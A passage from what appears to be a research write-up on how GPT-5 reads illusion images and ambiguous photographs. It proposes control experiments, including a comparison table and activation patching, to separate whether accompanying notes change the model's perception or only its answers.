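However, accurate visual analysis should also have given the right answers for the originals. Most of them show two shapes of equal size, but GPT-5 now usually failed to say so. Under the same instruction, it answered every question about the unaltered controls correctly, so it wasn't calling everything unequal. The surrounding pattern may have misled it, as it misleads people. The instruction changed the answers, but without measurements of the hidden states we can't tell whether it changed the representation of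 the shapes.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Four comparisons would distinguish most of these possibilities for the staircase. The notes should give the position of the greenery but not the direction of travel, so that neither the note nor the ambiguous picture is enough by itself to determine that direction.

| Input | Selection | Default | Recall | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
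| A new ambiguous photograph with each of two opposite notes | Follows the note | Gives the usual answer both times | Has no caption to recall | Follows the note |
| A new, clear photograph with a note that suggests the opposite | Follows the picture | Gives the usual answer | Has no caption to recall | Follows the note |
| A plain grey picture with each note | Gives no consistent answer | Gives the usual answer | Has no caption to recall | Follows the note |
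| A famous photograph without a note, edited to contradict its caption | Follows the picture | Gives the usual answer | Repeats the caption | Follows the picture |

The clear photographs should show both directions equally often, so that a model cannot score well by always choosing the same one. The experiment again needs an irrelevant note of the same length as a baseline. Several people or models should write the notes, and the experimenter should swap the order of the answer options and also ask the question without any options. A model should get credit for an ambiguous photograph only if it answers correctly after each of the two notes.

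If the answers fit selection, we would still need to know whether the note changed the patch representations or only the read-out. As with the animal anagrams, running the test with the note before and after the picture would help to tell which. With the note first, we could also insert the patch representations from the run with one note into the run with the other, while preventing all later tokens from attending to the notes directly. If the answer changed with the patch representations, the note's effect on them would be enough to change the model's reading of the staircase.
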